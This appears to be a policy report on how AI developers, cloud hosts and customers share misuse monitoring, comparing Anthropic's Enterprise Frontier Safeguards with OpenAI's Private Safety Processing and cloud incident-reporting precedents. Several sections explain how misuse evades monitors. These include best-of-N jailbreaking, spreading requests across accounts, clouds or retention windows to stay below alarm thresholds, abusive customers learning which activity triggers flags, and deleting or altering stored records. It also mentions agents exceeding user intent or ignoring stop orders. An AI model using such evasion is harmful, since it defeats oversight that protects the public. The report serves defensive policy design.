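A host that withholds content may still pass on statistics. The AWS Service Terms in ConductAtlas allow AWS to share information about a customer's use of a model with the model's developer, but not the customer's content. AWS may also tell Anthropic when requests carry metadata from certain Anthropic products, such as its programming tool Claude Code. In April 2026, Microsoft was sharing Claude customers' contact information, transaction details and usage volume with Anthropic.

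| Host and model | Content | Flags | Usage statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Claude Fable | None; AWS keeps all of it | No published duty to pass them on | AWS may share them |
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | None; AWS does not retain it | No published duty to pass them on | AWS may share them |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | None; AWS keeps flagged traffic | No published duty to pass them on | AWS may share them |
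| Agent Platform, "Advanced AI" models | Open to the developer's automated tools; Google also requires sharing for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Whatever the developer's own tools find | Not specified in the monitoring rules |
| Foundry, Claude | Anthropic processes it | Anthropic's own safeguards raise them | Volume, transactions and customer contacts |

The most important unknown is whether AWS tells Anthropic when an account on Bedrock is flagged for misuse. AWS's permission to share information without content seems broad enough to cover such a notice, but nothing in its published rules commits it to sending one. The two companies may have agreed on this privately. If they have not, AWS could suspend a customer for misusing Claude and Anthropic might never learn why.

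Anthropic would then miss a chance to fix the weakness that the customer had exploited. The time it has to report under the American state laws might not start running either. A developer negotiating with a cloud host should ask for notice of confirmed misuse, including the model version, the type of violation and the action taken, all of which the host can provide without quoting a prompt.

### Why requests have to be linked

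Anthropic's argument for retention is that some misuse can't be seen in any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many small tasks that each look like routine technical work.

Suppose that each of 50 requests adds 0.2 to a suspicion score, and that an alarm goes off at 6. A monitor that scores each request separately never raises the alarm, but one that links the requests and adds up their scores raises it at the thirtieth.

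If the same person splits the requests evenly over five accounts, each account reaches only 2 unless the monitor can connect them. Lowering the alarm threshold to 2 would catch all five, but it would also flag any customer who sends ten mildly suspicious requests, such as a security firm testing its own systems.

If the accounts are on different clouds, even a host that links its own accounts perfectly can miss the pattern. With two accounts on Bedrock, two on Google's Agent Platform and one on Foundry, the totals are 4 for AWS, 4 for Google and 2 for Microsoft's platform, so no alarm goes off. AWS can compare customers across Bedrock, including those who use models from several developers, but it cannot see Google's logs.

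The developer is in the best position to combine the scores, because its model is in use on all three clouds. With its access to Foundry and its automated tools on Google's platform, Anthropic might combine scores of 2 and 4, but their total would reach the alarm threshold only at the last of those 30 requests. It could raise the alarm earlier if AWS passed on its score of 4. AWS could share the score without sharing any content, provided that the companies had some way to recognise the same person, such as a shared payment detail or a fingerprint of near-identical prompts. Usage statistics would hardly help, because 20 requests is not an unusual number.

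The retention rules limit what a monitor can add up. If the person sends one request every two days, a 30-day window contains only 15 of them, and the score stays at 3 even with every account linked. Under AWS's rule for OpenAI models, a request too mild to be flagged leaves nothing for later analysis, although a host could keep a running score without keeping the text. Real classifiers are unlikely to add up scores this simply, but the same limits apply to any method that needs several requests to recognise a pattern.

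Stolen credentials are another reason to look at traffic over time. Someone who steals a bank's access key appears to the host as the bank, a customer with a good record. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. To notice the theft, a monitor has to compare them with the bank's usual behaviour. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has seen this kind of misuse, but it does not give the number of cases. The argument for linking requests is sound, but there is little public evidence of how much misuse 30-day retention has caught.

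### Objections from customers, and the replies

Many customers had chosen Bedrock because it kept their data away from model developers. Farris argued that without this neutrality, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". Microsoft, which also sells Claude, reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the retention requirement (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*).

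Anthropic replied that it does not train on enterprise data without permission and that by default none of its staff can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These controls make casual snooping unlikely, but they do not help a law firm that is not allowed to show privileged documents to any outsider. Anthropic later acknowledged that many customers in regulated industries need their own staff to do the review. Since AWS's September change, Anthropic can no longer read conversations retained on Bedrock, but AWS still stores them and its staff may read them.

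US law requires a hospital to have a business associate agreement (BAA) with a company that handles patients' data on its behalf. After the June launch, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quoted a Bedrock customer who had a BAA with AWS and asked how to get one with Anthropic. Anthropic now directs customers who have a BAA with it to a list of the configurations in which they can use Covered Models. On Bedrock, a second agreement is probably unnecessary now that AWS does not share content with Anthropic. A hospital should still check that its BAA with AWS covers storing prompts for 30 days and possible human review.

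European customers objected on several legal grounds. Under the June rules, Anthropic became a sub-processor, an additional company handling personal data, so customers had to revise contracts and records and reconsider their legal basis for each use. Farris also pointed to the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. On Bedrock, the September change deals with much of the sub-processor objection but does little about the CLOUD Act objection, because AWS is also an American company.

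Cloud providers also differ in where they process and store data. AWS stores retained data in the region that processes the request, which may differ from the customer's own if the customer allows routing between regions. Google keeps its logs in the region or group of regions that the customer selected. On Foundry, customers could choose only global or US processing for Claude when it became generally available in mid-2026, and InfoQ quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had ruled it out for this reason. Anthropic listed European availability on Foundry as "Coming 2026".

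Customers' security teams also complained that they had no warning. AWS introduced the data-sharing setting at the same time as the models, and anyone with a suitable key could switch it on for a whole account. Changes made through the newer of Bedrock's two interfaces appeared in the audit logs under an unfamiliar source name, so existing alarms could miss them. Farris added that when AWS announced the models, it had not yet published instructions for blocking the setting across an organisation.

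AWS replied that customers remain in control, because it shares nothing until they opt in and blocks any request that conflicts with their setting. It later published advice on confining Fable 5 to separate projects. AWS's reply addresses the charge that it took data without consent, but not the complaint about timing. Google's addendum goes further on timing by requiring Google to give 30 days' notice before it applies the "Advanced AI" rules to a generally available feature that a customer may already be using.

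## Monitoring when the customer keeps the records

A customer that cannot let a developer or cloud host keep its prompts may still be willing to keep them itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a monitoring system that uses records kept by the customer. Automated checks scan these records and link requests over time, while the developer's staff see none of the content. The systems differ mainly in who receives the results, as Anthropic's sends its flags to the customer, while OpenAI's alerts the customer and also sends OpenAI a short signal.

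### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the version now in public beta. It works roughly as follows:

1. A customer's employee or software sends Claude a request, and Claude answers.
2. The prompt and the answer go into storage in the customer's own cloud account. The customer encrypts them with its own keys and decides who may open them. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy.
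3. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, for signs of stolen credentials, and for AI agents that exceed their users' intentions, such as an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database.
4. When the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case". The customer's security team can fetch it from storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software that collects its other security alerts.
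5. The team looks up the conversations in its own records and decides what to do.

A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. A customer could probably forward one to Anthropic without disclosing anything confidential, but Anthropic would learn little from it about how the misuse worked.

It is unclear how much customers tell Anthropic after they investigate a flag. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) says that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic's September announcement doesn't mention reporting back, and says only that flags go directly to customers and that "their people take it from there". If reporting back is a courtesy rather than a contractual duty, a developer would hear of far fewer cases.

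Who operates the detection also depends on the cloud. Anthropic operates it on its own platform, but Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider operates it and the data never leaves the provider's environment. Anthropic has neither the records nor the detector there, so it depends on the host or the customer to tell it about any flag.

When a model reaches customers through an integrator, either the integrator or its customer may hold the records. Anthropic says it is working to support other companies' products that serve eligible customers, and its announcement includes statements from two such companies that seem to describe different arrangements. Cognition, which sells AI programming agents, says that customers' data and identities "never leave our side". Snowflake, a data company, says that the data stays in the customer's environment. A flag might therefore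 go to the integrator in one product and to the integrator's customer in another. Someone setting up monitoring should find out who holds the records, because a company without them can do little with a flag.

The beta opened to eligible customers on 23 November, according to Abdullahi. It covers Anthropic's own platform, the Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google's cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay for the storage.

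### Zero data retention in the meantime

The temporary zero data retention for customers waiting for EFS covers Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic limits it to a customer's internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may offer it to their own eligible business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's usage policy and enforcement systems still apply, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

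Anthropic says the arrangement is available "for a limited time" and gives no end date. On Bedrock it ends on 31 December 2026, when AWS's usual retention rule starts to apply. Bedrock customers that want to keep their own records instead have had less than six weeks to switch since the beta opened.

Until these customers switch, nobody can search their past requests for patterns. Many of the customers are banks, hospitals and law firms, so some of the most sensitive uses of the model get the least monitoring over time.

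### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately. PSP adds automated checks across related interactions, which are meant to catch both deliberate misuse and an AI agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.

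With zero data retention, the records stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. Otherwise, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

When the checks identify a risk, the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff do not see the content. A customer that wants to appeal, or to explain that its work was legitimate, can choose to send OpenAI the relevant records.

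The one exception follows from American law, which requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI therefore keeps images that a classifier flags as such, and its staff review them, even for zero-retention customers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, PSP also excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, because zero data retention never applied to them.

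Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a wider rollout and a technical white paper for September. By late November, OpenAI's documentation for API customers listed PSP among its data controls and referred readers to the white paper and a set-up guide. Customers still need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and those who use it with PSP must set up their own storage.

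According to the documentation, OpenAI can also tighten the terms for a particular customer in two ways, after notifying it in writing. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI sets no general end date for zero data retention, but a customer can lose it for a given model.

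Private Retention may not keep every request. According to the documentation for at least two of OpenAI's interfaces, OpenAI may retain flagged content "and a sample of requests". If someone sent 50 mildly suspicious requests, none of them flagged individually, an illustrative 10% sample would leave about five for the checks to link. The customer should also confirm who holds the encryption keys. The August preview gave them to the customer, but the November description of Private Retention says only that the logs are encrypted.

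Both designs require customers to trust software that reads everything and reveals almost nothing. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that technical guarantees can support this trust better than a written policy can. One such guarantee is remote attestation, in which a machine gives cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are probably awkward because attackers keep changing their methods, so the detector has to change too, and customers would have to check each new version.

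### The two designs compared

| | EFS on Anthropic's platforms | EFS on Bedrock and Google's cloud | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | The customer | The customer, within the host's cloud | The customer, or OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer | The customer, according to the August preview |
| Who runs the detection | Anthropic | AWS or Google | OpenAI |
| Who sees a flag | The customer | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees its category and severity |
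| Who may act | The customer; Anthropic can enforce its usage policy | The customer; the host can suspend the account | The customer; OpenAI can act against the account |
| What the developer learns | What the customer reports back | What the customer or host passes on | Category and severity, and anything the customer chooses to share |

When Anthropic runs the detection itself, it may also learn that a Safety Case exists. The restrictions Pogorelec describes apply to conversation content, which a count of each customer's cases would not reveal. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it keeps such a count.

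### How many cases reach the developer

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that customers run 10 million sessions and that 100 of them are serious misuse. A detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.01% of the innocent sessions:

- True flags: 90% of 100 = 90
- False flags: 0.01% of 9,999,900 = about 1,000
- Share of flags that are true: 90 out of 1,090 = about 8%

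Under EFS, the customers have to find the 90 true flags among the 1,090. If they confirm half of the true flags and pass them on, the developer learns of 45 of the 100 cases. The detector missed 10, and the customers did not pass on the other 45.

A developer in this position would gain little from improving its detector and more from improving its agreement with customers. If the detector caught all 100 cases but customers still passed on only half, the developer would learn of 50. If the detector still caught 90% but customers passed on nine out of ten true flags, the developer would learn of 81.

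False alarms can also make customers less careful. If 500 customers share the sessions equally, each receives about two flags on average, and at least 410 of them never receive a true one. A security team that has only ever seen false alarms may close the next flag after a quick look. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would leave about 100 false flags, so nearly half of all flags would be true. The detector would still find the same 90 cases, but customers would have more reason to investigate.

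With PSP, OpenAI would receive a signal for all 1,090 flags but could not tell which 90 were true. If it suspended an account for every signal, about 11 suspensions would be wrong for each correct one. It could ask the customers, but it would then depend on their answers, much as Anthropic does.

Counting signals by account would help, but OpenAI would also need to know what kind of business each customer runs. If false alarms fell at random on the 500 customers, ten on one account would be extremely unlikely, so OpenAI would have good reason to investigate. But false alarms do not fall at random. For example, a security company that tests its own systems would produce many every month.

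These numbers are invented, and neither company's announcement gives an error rate for its detector. Anthropic's announcement quotes many satisfied customers praising the control they have over their data. Their praise is good evidence that regulated companies will accept EFS, but it doesn't indicate how much misuse EFS catches.

The flags also affect the legal deadlines for reporting incidents. In California, New York and Illinois, a Safety Case that stays with the customer probably does not trigger the developer's deadline. A signal with only a category and a severity would rarely trigger it either, because "cyber misuse, high severity" does not establish that anyone suffered harm. But the signal would give OpenAI a reason to ask what happened, which could matter if a regulator later wanted to know why it had not asked.

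### A stolen key

Suppose an attacker steals a bank's access key and uses the bank's account to write malware. The bank is the victim and wants to stop it. The bank can also quickly ask the employee who normally uses the key whether they made the requests, which the developer could not do. EFS looks specifically for signs of stolen credentials, and sending the flag straight to the bank is probably the fastest way to get the key cancelled.

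The attacker may also hold keys from other companies. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report, as Pogorelec summarises it, described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If five banks each cancel one key and tell nobody, each protects itself, but the attacker moves on to a sixth. Anthropic says EFS links activity across sessions and accounts, but does not say whether it links activity across customers. With PSP, OpenAI would at least see five signals of the same category. It could warn other customers, but without the content it could not be sure that the same attacker was behind all five.

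The bank should also make sure the stolen key does not give access to the storage that holds the records. An attacker who can delete the records can remove the evidence, and possibly traffic that the next scan would have covered.

### A rogue employee

When an employee misuses the model, the employer is again well placed to investigate, because it knows the person's job and can check other systems they used. Anthropic found that large companies already monitor for insider threats and wanted help extending this to AI agents. OpenAI makes zero-retention customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

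The employer has less reason to report the case to the developer. It may prefer to dismiss the person quietly, particularly if the misuse harmed someone outside the company who could sue. Dismissal solves the employer's problem, but if the employee had found a way around the model's safeguards, others could still use it. The 45 cases in the example would therefore be a biased sample of the 90, probably with many stolen keys and few cases of employee misuse.

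OpenAI would receive a signal even if the employer did not want to report. But a signal that contains only a category and a severity would not show which technique was used, so OpenAI would still need the employer's records to fix the weakness.

Either design fails if the employee is the one who handles the alerts. An administrator with access to both the storage and the alerts could close the case and delete the records. The usual precaution is to have different people manage the storage and the alerts. The audit logging that EFS customers can set up would also help if someone other than the administrator reads the logs.

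### A customer that is itself the abuser

Suppose a criminal group sets up a software company and uses its account to develop extortion tools. EFS would send the flags to the criminals, who would not report themselves and would learn which of their activities trigger flags. They could then change their approach until the flags stopped.

Anthropic has other defences. Its real-time classifiers can still block individual requests, and *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company investigates patterns of violations and may act against whole accounts. Anthropic also decides which organisations are eligible for EFS, so a newly formed company without a record might not qualify. That check would not stop an established company that later turned to misuse, or one that criminals had bought.

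PSP handles this case better because OpenAI receives a signal that the customer cannot withhold, and it can act against the account without the customer's cooperation. If the signals are serious but unclear, OpenAI can move the customer to Safety Retention and have staff read the flagged content. But it has to give notice first, which warns the abuser. The documentation also does not provide for access to content from before the change.

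An abusive customer that controls the storage could also delete records before a scan or store altered ones. A developer could detect either by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each request, which wouldn't reveal the text. Neither company's announcement mentions such a check or explains what happens when records are missing.

When the customer keeps the records, a developer needs at least one source of information that does not pass through the customer. A signal giving a category and a severity might be enough at first. Anthropic could add a similar signal to EFS without seeing any content, but customers who chose EFS because flags go only to them might object.

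### Studying use in aggregate

A developer can also learn from many conversations without people reading them. In Clio, a tool Anthropic has had since 2024, a model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio groups similar conversations, and a model summarises each group, leaving out personal details. Clio then discards groups that are too small and shows analysts the summaries of the rest. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* describes two related methods at Anthropic, a privacy-preserving tool for analysing traffic and "hierarchical summarization", which combines summaries of individual interactions to detect large-scale harms such as influence operations.

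Classifiers find the kinds of misuse their designers thought of. Grouping conversations can also reveal unexpected uses, because it does not start from a list of forbidden topics. It also shows how common a use is, which case reports alone do not. For example, ten reports of bad medical advice suggest a much higher rate of bad advice if 1,000 people asked for medical advice than if 10 million did.

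Grouping and summarizing conversations can hide rare misuse. Suppose the system discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and the 100 cases of serious misuse in the earlier example are of ten unrelated kinds, with ten sessions each. If each kind forms its own group, the system discards all ten groups. If the sessions are instead placed in larger groups, such as ordinary programming questions, the summaries will probably not mention them.

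Even when a group is large enough to appear, its summary does not identify the account to close, the victim to warn or the safeguard that failed. It also cannot show what happened after the conversation ended. A report that a customer's agent deleted a patient database on a certain date, with the model version and the instructions the agent had received, gives engineers a specific failure to reproduce and fix, which a summary such as "users ask for help managing medical databases" does not.

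Aggregate analysis also requires access to the conversations. EFS permits this access only for automated safety monitoring, so Anthropic could run a tool like Clio on these records only if that counted as safety monitoring or the customer agreed separately. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the host would have to run the tool and send Anthropic the summaries.

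## Cloud shared responsibility as a template

A developer that depends on hosts and customers for information has to agree with them on who does what. Cloud companies have long faced a similar problem, because they run the machines while their customers decide what to put on them. They deal with it through shared responsibility, a written division of security duties between provider and customer.

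### How cloud providers divide security

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and the software that divides a physical machine among customers. Each customer protects what it runs and stores there.

The division of duties between provider and customer depends on the type of service. A customer that rents a virtual server through Amazon EC2 has to update the operating system, secure its applications and configure the firewall. With Amazon S3, a storage service, AWS also runs the operating system, and the customer mainly has to classify its data, choose the encryption and decide who has access. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* also divides duties according to whether the customer buys finished software, a development platform or bare infrastructure.

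Suppose a hospital stores patient files in S3 and accidentally makes them public. The hospital is responsible, even though the files are on AWS's disks. If an attacker got in through a flaw in S3 itself, AWS would be responsible. The hospital and AWS both know this in advance.

### The division for an AI supply chain

Microsoft has extended the shared responsibility model to AI with three layers. The platform layer runs the model and filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer is the product built around the model, including its connections to data and other software. The usage layer covers who may use the product, for what, and with what training. Responsibility generally lies with whoever performs the task, so a company that buys a finished Copilot product has fewer duties than one that builds its own tool on Azure.

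Microsoft puts the machines that run the model and the protection of its weights in the same layer, which fits poorly when one company trains the model and another hosts it. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), separates the machines from the protection of the weights. It divides an AI system into five layers and eight roles, with exactly one accountable party for each component. According to CoSAI, AWS had not published its own shared responsibility model for AI by late May 2026.

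For the four parties in this report's chain, CoSAI's division looks roughly like this:

| Party | What it must protect | What it must tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and built-in safety systems | The model's intended use, known weaknesses and versions |
| Cloud host | The computing infrastructure and the separation between customers | Incidents on its platform |
| Integrator | The application, its guardrails and its access to data and tools | Nothing listed |
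| End user | Its own data, usage policy and staff training | Problems noticed during use |

CoSAI illustrates the division with a prompt injection attack, in which someone feeds a customer-service chatbot text that overrides its instructions and makes it reveal personal data from a connected database. The developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting it. The host is accountable for keeping the damage from spreading to other customers, and the integrator for guardrails that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation using the chatbot is accountable for deciding which data it could reach and for having an incident plan.

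### Protective duties are clearer than duties to inform

The developer could improve the model's resistance after such an attack only if it heard about the attack. CoSAI's example does not specify who would tell the developer.

CoSAI's framework lists 35 responsibilities for eight roles, and only four involve informing anyone outside the company. The developer must document its model and publish vulnerabilities, the host must give notice of platform incidents, and users must report problems. CoSAI does not specify who should receive users' reports or how quickly, and none of the application developer's four duties involves reporting. AWS's and Microsoft's descriptions of shared responsibility do not require the provider or the customer to tell the other about an incident.

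These documents are overviews, and companies have other duties to report incidents. Cloud contracts often require notice of a data breach, and EU data-protection law requires a company that processes personal data for another company to notify that company of breaches. CoSAI also advises organisations to write escalation procedures and rehearse incidents with their vendors, but it leaves the content of those procedures to each organisation and the consequences of a failure to contracts and the law. A developer that adopted shared responsibility as it stands would know who should have prevented an incident but would have little assurance of being told that one had happened.

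Where cloud companies do pass on information reliably, a separate rule or channel usually requires it.

### Abuse complaints

The oldest such channel is the abuse complaint. When someone attacks a website from a rented server, the website's owner can see the server's internet address, look up which cloud company it belongs to, and send that company the address and the time of the attack. The company identifies the account, asks the customer to explain or stop, and can suspend the account.

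This works even if the customer doesn't cooperate and the provider reads nothing on the server, but the victim needs an address to report. A victim of AI-written fraud has no similar clue to who developed the model.

AI agents are a partial exception. An agent that breaks into a website leaves the address of the machine it ran on, so the complaint reaches the company hosting the agent. That company may not know which model the agent used, and even if it does, it may have no duty to tell the model's developer.

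### FedRAMP's incident rules

FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Its earlier rules required providers to report suspected and confirmed incidents within one hour of identifying them. The reports went to the affected agencies, FedRAMP and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the government's defence against cyberattacks.

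The one-hour deadline was strict, but FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) acknowledges that most providers were not following the procedures properly. FedRAMP replaced the procedures in June 2026.

Under the new rules, set out in FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, a provider first decides whether an incident has affected, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data. If so, it can rate the likely effect on agencies from 1 to 5. The rating and the service's certification class determine when the first report is due:

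| Certification class | Ratings 3 to 5 | Rating 2 | Rating 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (low) | 6 hours | 1 business day | 1 business day |
| C (moderate) | 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 business day |
| D (high) | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |

The provider then sends regular updates and a final report. It cannot gain time by leaving the incident unrated, because the deadline for a rating of 5 then applies. FedRAMP must also review providers periodically, and a lack of reports is one of the grounds for a review.

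However, the clock starts only when the provider has finished evaluating the incident. If staff at a class C service detect a serious intrusion at 9:00 on Monday and conclude at 9:00 on Friday that it affected federal data, their report is due at 10:00 on Friday, 97 hours after detection. The rules require a prompt evaluation, but FedRAMP has explained that a provider does not violate them by regularly waiting days before evaluating incidents. FedRAMP expects agencies to reconsider using such a provider.

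Providers no longer have to report incidents to CISA under these rules. They inform the affected agency, which then informs CISA. FedRAMP reasoned that only the agency can tell how much an incident matters to it, because stolen files might be copies of public documents or highly sensitive records.

The new rules have applied since 4 July 2026 to providers seeking certification under 20x, FedRAMP's newer route. Providers certified under the older Rev5 route must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until 1 June. It is too early to know whether the new rules produce more reports than the old ones.

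Some AI incidents would qualify. FedRAMP mentions an AI agent with far too many permissions as a 2026 example of how a cloud service can be destroyed from within. But if a chatbot gives an agency's employee false legal advice, no data has leaked or changed, so the provider has nothing to report. Even when an incident qualifies, the rules do not list the model's developer as a recipient of the report.

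### The US defence clause

The US defence department's rule covers a longer supply chain. The clause *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) is part of DFARS, the department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. It protects sensitive but unclassified defence information on contractors' own systems.

A contractor that discovers a cyber incident affecting such a system or its information must:

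1. look for evidence that someone compromised defence information, including on other systems the intruder may have reached
2. report to the department within 72 hours of discovering the incident
3. send any malicious software it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center
4. preserve images of the affected systems and relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days after reporting
5. give the department access to further information or equipment if it needs them for a forensic analysis.

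The 90 days give the department time to decide whether it wants the evidence. A duty to preserve evidence helps only if the company still has it when the duty begins, and a host that deletes prompts after 30 days may already have deleted it.

The contractor must include the whole clause in subcontracts that involve the protected information, changing only the names of the parties. Because this "flow-down clause" includes the instruction to pass it on, it also reaches subcontractors further down the chain that the department has never dealt with. A contractor that stores protected information with an outside cloud provider must also ensure that the provider complies with the reporting and evidence requirements.

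A subcontractor reports an incident directly to the department, then gives the report's number to the company above it as soon as practicable. The main contractor thus learns that an incident occurred without necessarily learning the details, and the subcontractor does not have to reveal its weaknesses to a possible competitor.

Direct reporting is also faster. If news of an incident had to pass through three companies, each with 72 hours to tell the next recipient, the department might not hear for nine days. Direct reporting by the company that discovers the incident keeps the limit at three days, however long the chain is.

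The clause is changing more in form than in substance. The law firm Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'* found that a reorganisation in February 2026 left its security and reporting duties intact. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a temporary instruction from July, contains a June 2026 version of the clause that defines "cyber incident" and the protected information as before. Contractors may have old and new versions in different contracts, so they should check which one applies to each.

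Most other federal agencies may soon have a similar rule. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026) reports that a proposed regulation would require contractors to report unauthorised access to sensitive unclassified data within 72 hours of discovery. An earlier draft allowed only eight hours and also covered suspected incidents. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days. An unnamed industry source told Starks that 72 hours was largely a policy decision, so a company writing an AI reporting rule should not assume that testing showed it to be the best deadline.

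Contractors also complained that agencies do not always mark sensitive information, which leaves contractors unsure what the rule covers. An integrator would have the same difficulty if it were required to report "harmful model behaviour" but given no examples.

The DFARS clause may not bind a developer. According to Miles & Stockbridge, contracting officers leave it out when they buy only commercial off-the-shelf products, a category that might include standard access to a model. The clause covers only contractors' unclassified systems.

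### The 2023 theft of government email

In 2023, hackers backed by the Chinese state broke into email accounts on Microsoft's cloud. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Fortune (2024). They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

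The intruders had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge credentials that the email service accepted. Protecting that key was Microsoft's job under any version of shared responsibility. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the theft, concluded that it was preventable and blamed a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*).

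The State Department discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft. The department had paid for a premium licence whose logs recorded when someone opened individual emails, and its security staff had written an alert for unusual access, which went off in June 2023. Many other customers had cheaper licences without these logs, so their staff could not have found the intrusion in the same way.

Microsoft had left customers to monitor their own mailboxes but charged extra for the logs they needed to do it. After criticism, it made more of its logs available at no extra cost.

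An integrator can be in the same position. If a host charges extra for logs of blocked requests, or does not offer them, the integrator may be unable to notice an attack on its product and so have nothing to pass on to the developer. The theft also shows why customers' logs matter even when the supplier is at fault, since the State Department found a failure inside Microsoft that Microsoft had missed.

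### An Israeli military unit's use of Azure

The State Department had every reason to report what it found. In 2025, Microsoft had to investigate a customer that did not.

In August that year, the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The recordings came from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

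Microsoft had looked into the Israeli military's use of its products before, and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a new review with an outside law firm. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in September that the reviewers had not looked at the customer's content because of the company's privacy commitments. They relied on Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, and staff emails and messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

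Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its reporting drew on sources Microsoft could not have used. But the unit had time to react. It moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, the Guardian reported.

Microsoft's records had not led it to allege mass surveillance, but once journalists did, it knew what to look for and had enough records to check the claim. A large storage bill in the Netherlands is consistent with mass surveillance, but also with video archives or backups.

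A developer that receives only usage statistics from a cloud host is in much the same position. It should keep those statistics, because they may let it confirm a later report without reading any prompts. But it cannot count on journalists to supply the report. A small fraud operation, unlike Unit 8200's project, is not large, politically important or known to people willing to talk.

### What transfers to AI

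A written division of duties transfers well from cloud computing to AI monitoring if it also covers information sharing. For each kind of incident, it should specify who must tell whom, what the report must contain and how soon it is due. CoSAI's table of protective duties would need another column, with an entry for the integrator.

Standard logs also carry over from cloud to AI, and the 2023 theft is a strong reason to include them in the basic price. CoSAI's list for AI agents is a reasonable start. It includes the agent's identity and session, the tools it used and their inputs, its messages to other agents, human overrides, and attempts to exceed its limits. For a developer, the log should also record the model version. Customers can keep these logs themselves, which avoids part of the dispute over retention on Bedrock.

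Flow-down is harder to apply to AI models because the buyer would have to report to the supplier. The Pentagon, as the buyer, can make its suppliers report to it because a contractor that refuses the clause loses the sale. An AI developer is the supplier, and it may lose a customer by insisting on a reporting clause.

Developers of the most capable models have some bargaining power. AWS accepted Anthropic's retention requirement for Fable 5, and Google already makes resellers of "Advanced AI" models pass its duties on to their customers. The same contracts could pass on a duty to report incidents.

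### What does not transfer

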